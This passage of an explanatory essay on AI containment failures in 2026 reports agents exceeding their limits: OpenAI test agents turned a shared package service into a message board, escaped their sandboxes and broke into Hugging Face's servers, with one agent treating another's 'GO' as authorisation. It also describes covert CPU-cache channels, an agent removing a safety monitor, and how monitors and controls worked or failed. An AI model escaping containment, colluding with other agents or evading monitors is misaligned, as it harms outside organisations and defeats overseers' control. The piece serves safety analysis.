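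### Four rules for staff

An organisation could separate its staff, letting some work with the AI systems and giving others the authority to act outside. This would have changed the chatbot cases, in which one person read the persona's text, decided to publish it and owned the account. But none of the cases tested it. The nearest support comes from AISI, where the security team noticed stray data that the team running the evaluation had missed. If 20 of the 200 staff work on the AI side and 180 on the human side, only the 20 are directly exposed to what the agents write, although 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of colleagues can still talk across the boundary.

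**Two-person release.** The GitHub case favours requiring two people to approve a release, since Demir gave a warning before the maintainer refused. It also shows that an AI can fake a second reviewer, as it did with the German engineer. The rule therefore works only if the organisation knows that both approvers are real people and neither the AI nor the author of the change can choose them. A human attacker had already exploited the lack of such a rule. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) recounts how a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, built trust over two years and then approved his own version containing a backdoor. Requiring someone else's approval would have made this harder, but the code was well disguised, and a colleague who had trusted him for two years might have approved it.

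An employer can disable copy and paste, and block removable drives, on the machines that display an AI's output. Like a volume limit at a gateway, this protects large files much better than short texts. A person typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 24,000 years to retype a 1-terabyte model, but only two and a half minutes to retype a 100-word paragraph. One commenter on Lopez's essay thought that about a paragraph was enough to bring a persona back in another chatbot. If so, a copying limit would inconvenience a user attached to a persona but not stop them. None of these reports measured how such a limit affects people.

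**Training.** AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, and employers can teach Demir's habit of checking a doubtful claim with another source. However, one student's success is only an anecdote, and the testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, which suggests that alertness is unreliable. Training should help most against deception and carelessness, where people would act differently if they knew more.

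Training is less effective against attachment. In the chat logs, one user showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' views that contradicted its claims, and the chatbot persuaded the user to dismiss them. A commenter on Lopez's essay had heard about the personas and set out to study them, then spent from April to late June in what they described as an altered mental state. That account is anonymous and unverified, but it describes someone who knew what to look for. If an employee becomes attached to an AI, moving them to other work would probably help more than another course.

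## What failed in the laboratories' isolated environments in 2026

AI companies train and test new models in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the outside world and often from each other. Several of these environments failed in 2026. In the most serious case, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident was an unplanned test of a real boundary that lasted for weeks and left detailed records.

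Two long accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI systems for safety, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove anything that wasn't already public, though the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

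### A service that every sandbox shared

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for such work, because it wanted to know the models' full ability.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, which was meant to keep it off the internet and away from agents working on other tasks. But agents that write software need packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers usually download from public websites. OpenAI kept copies on an internal service called Artifactory, made by JFrog, and let the agents fetch them there. Artifactory had its own internet connection so that it could download packages it didn't yet hold.

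Artifactory was therefore a gateway, but it supplied software and did not check messages. Many sandboxes connected to it, so one agent could find whatever another had managed to leave there. An agent that could make Artifactory send requests for it would also gain the internet connection its own sandbox lacked. Lampson's rule on called services would have required OpenAI to confine Artifactory as strictly as the agents that used it.

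The agents could leave their first messages without breaking into anything, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for fetching packages that also let them write files. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. The separation between agents failed because nobody had built it into Artifactory, the one service they shared.

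### From a note to a message board

The first known file that an agent left in Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that linked to online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the documents through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent needed a file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

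By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, helped in part by information from the message board. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around then. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the next stage, in July, did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

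Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. The next day a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began two weeks later. The alert worked, and investigators found its cause. They then had to judge how serious it was, and an agent leaving notes in a package store may not have looked like an emergency to people trained to look for human intruders. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

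The agents' traffic eventually overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, which erased the message board, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

After the repair, many sandboxes were still connected to one service that could reach the internet. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. Later that day they found another way to leave notes, and a second message board began.

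### Five days in July

According to Wijk and colleagues, that week's ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents. More than 50 joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents joined.

The total comes to about 58 messages and files per agent. A rate limit of 100 messages a day, like the one for the stock-keeping agent in the hospital example, would not have stopped the average agent even if it had written everything in one day. A few coordinating agents wrote far more. The agents on the board had no approved reason to contact each other, so banning all contact between them would have been simpler than limiting the number of messages, provided that the ban covered the package service.

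One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took these on and passed parts of them to more agents. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for things that might be useful to the group, such as passwords. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the public web, and it posted them to the board.

The next day agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to break into its servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The attack didn't improve their scores.

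More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Others left the board after recognising that the activity was wrong. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

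No person had approved anything. The fake engineer had tried something similar on a human, pressing a GitHub maintainer to accept bad code. If agents are to wait for permission, it must come through a channel that other agents can't write to, and the waiting agents must be able to tell that channel from others.

An air gap around OpenAI's research network would have stopped these agents from reaching Hugging Face, as long as nobody carried their messages out. It would not have affected the board, because the agents and Artifactory were all inside the network. It also would not have protected OpenAI's own systems, which the agents did attack. By 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster that supported the research sandboxes.

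On the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator control of the service. The keys were still there because ending a run removed the agents but not what they had stored. Babcock and colleagues had asked for isolation between tests to prevent this kind of carry-over.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two investigations. This was 23 days after the earlier alert, which had not stopped the run.

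In its first public statement, in July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the later chronology shows that the victim had already detected and ended the attack.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Most of the agents that looked for help on the board were stuck. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

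Some of the 198 tasks are probably impossible because the weakness they name can't be used to retrieve the data, and the people who built the test can't always tell in advance. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, well above 198. Both figures could be right if models found the answers to some impossible tasks by an unintended route.

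It is harder to say how much a task's impossibility itself contributed, because an agent that can't solve a task also works on it longer. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. They had more time to explore their surroundings, whatever their reason.

Training may also have encouraged the agents to look for ways around a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Some succeeded this way and received a reward, which makes a model more likely to try it again. OpenAI had also trained the internal model that led the attack to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

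The newsletter thezvi quotes a smaller OpenAI case that also involved a persistent model. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public task it was working on asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had found no weakness, partly because they stopped trying, so the sandbox's success in containing them was a poor guide to whether it would contain a more persistent model.

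OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and then stopping or asking for help. This seems worthwhile and should cost much less than rebuilding a network. Developers can't remove every impossible task in advance. The May notes began with documents that wouldn't open and a missing file, the kind of problems an office worker meets every week.

### Repairs, and a second escape

OpenAI began by removing the route the agents had used. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, took Artifactory out of the research environment and temporarily blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. It also paused some training of its latest models. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

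The longer-term plan in its technical report assumes that any single control can fail. High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine. The sandbox and the cluster of computers around it have separate network rules, so an agent that gets past the first set still has to get past the second. High-risk runs may not reach the internet, even through another service. The plan also aims to prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network rules.

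OpenAI extended its monitoring of *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It had already monitored many training runs this way, but not the evaluations that led to the July attack. The monitoring now covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would presumably have stopped the run that set off the alert on 27 June.

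OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident and made its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved.

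On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet because DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, was misconfigured. The model reached another company's chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours.

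Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient. That is a fair judgement of the boundary, which failed again within two months, but detection had improved a great deal. In July, agents had internet access for eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. OpenAI's response in September was still slow, but with the same response time in July, it would have stopped the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face's systems.

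### Training without the internet

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced, or "frontier", models and resumed it on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company presented this as a goal and conceded that it would be hard to make such documents as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

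On 23 October OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its models would train in an "offline world", a collection of stored web pages and applications in which a model can learn to search and browse without touching a real website. Agents may communicate only where the company has authorised it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban on live access will last until better safeguards justify lifting it, but that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

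The offline world was not an air gap, because it kept connections to some services for purposes such as logging and checking identities. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the environment, and they found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited access to the internet, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Artifactory had been a similar service, useful to the research but connected to more than the agents were supposed to reach.

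OpenAI also said that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the statement. OpenAI's claim is that the boundary and the monitors together were difficult to get past, which doesn't rule out a route. The result therefore depends on the monitors continuing to work and on people responding to their alerts.

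The attacking agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a covert channel between machines that had no network connection to each other, sending information through the processor hardware the machines shared. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which draws on a report in The Verge, OpenAI had asked the agents to exchange made-up secrets. The experiment shows that capable agents can find such a channel when told to look for one, but not that they do this in ordinary training.

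Disconnecting the building wouldn't close that channel, because both machines are inside it. Giving each agent its own physical computer would, but sharing hardware makes it affordable to run thousands of agents at once. OpenAI instead added checks to its monitoring to detect attempts at collaboration. Those checks need protection too, since The Vanguard USA mentions an agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work.

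UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many contacts with outside systems.

### Mistakes in configuration

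Other environments failed without agents having to defeat a security measure. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had meant to run cybersecurity tests offline, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to the public internet. Anthropic's tests failed in the same way, with Claude having internet access after being told it had none. Engadget includes Google among the companies whose models have reportedly misbehaved, but not all misbehavior involves failed isolation.

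In its July tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, and no technical barrier kept them away from real people and projects.

| Case | Intended separation | What failed | Who noticed or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training and tests, May to early July | Agents separate from each other, and many of them offline | Agents left messages in a shared package service and reached the internet through it | An internal team in late May; a security tool on 27 June; staff investigating an outage on 5 July |
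| OpenAI tests, July (the Hugging Face attack) | The same, after repairs | Agents found new flaws in the rebuilt service | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July |
| AISI tests, July | Internet access allowed, but attacks only on a simulated network | No technical barrier protected real targets | A student who saw the code on GitHub; AISI's security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
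| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | No internet | A configuration mistake left access open | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude | No internet | A configuration mistake left access open | Anthropic disclosed it |
| OpenAI training, 20 September | No internet | A configuration mistake left a path open, and the automatic shutdown failed | OpenAI's monitoring within 15 minutes; a person three minutes later |

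Configuration mistakes account for three of the six cases. They should be easier to find than unknown software flaws, because a tester can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox before the agents start. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear later, through human error or several small changes that seem unrelated, so testers have to keep testing. OpenAI plans automated checks that repeatedly confirm whether the controls still work.

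All six environments relied on logical separation rather than a true air gap, so these cases can't show how well an air gap would contain agents this capable. People can easily believe that an environment is offline when it isn't, as these cases show, so a laboratory that claims to have an air gap would also need to check carefully for forgotten connections.

As with the known air-gap breaches, there is no count of the environments that held, and the number of agents involved in an incident can't substitute for one. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents joined the board in July, but they didn't act independently, because they joined in response to other agents already being there. The number might have been close to zero if nobody had found the first message, and much higher if the runs had lasted longer. The July incident is therefore closer to one event than to 1,200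 for the purpose of estimating how often agents break out.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for signs of similar behaviour. Some of the autumn disclosures may reflect this search rather than a worsening problem, and laboratories that haven't looked as closely may have had incidents they don't know about.

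### Why better isolation may not be enough

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, thinks that laboratories can't solve the problem just by securing their test environments. She calls that approach a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She argues that a laboratory can strengthen a sandbox today, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. If they are still motivated to cheat on their tests, they will look as hard as they can for the remaining holes. She wants developers to change what the agents are motivated to do, and to agree on rules that apply to every company.

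The events of 2026 partly support the view that agents had outgrown the laboratories' defences. OpenAI repaired Artifactory in July, and agents got through the rebuilt version within two days. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research environment, but a model got out in September. The second failure is weaker evidence because it came from a configuration mistake that a less capable model might also have found.

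Defenders can also use the more capable models. OpenAI's attacking agents found flaws before the training runs resumed, and the company has set aside computing power to continue the search. Whether Cotra is right depends largely on whether laboratories can find and fix holes faster than their systems acquire new ones. The defender has to close every route an attacker could use, but it can search for as long as it likes before a run begins and can stop the run if an alert sounds. Removing a connection works better than repairing it, since an agent can't exploit a service it can't reach.

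Some evidence suggests that changing the agents' behaviour would help. OpenAI reports, as a preliminary result from its own test, that models became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the standard instructions and software that customers get. Among tens of thousands of agents, a hundredfold reduction would still leave some attempts. If 1,200 agents had misbehaved before, about 12 still would. Even a few could matter, because in May the first message board grew from a single note.

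Laboratories could still disconnect their systems fully, but The Vanguard USA reports a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that air-gapping AI data centres would carry heavy overhead. It also reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its offline world. If the leading companies all accept the burden of such restrictions, none falls behind the others by doing so, which removes some of the pressure that Vinge expected to favour the less confined machine.

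In November, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported another attempt to get out of a sandbox. An internal research model lost its sandbox's approved connection, so it wrote its own network code and probed nearby cloud services for a way to the internet. As in May, a tool failed and the agent carried on instead of reporting the fault. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxing as one of several layers of protection, alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.
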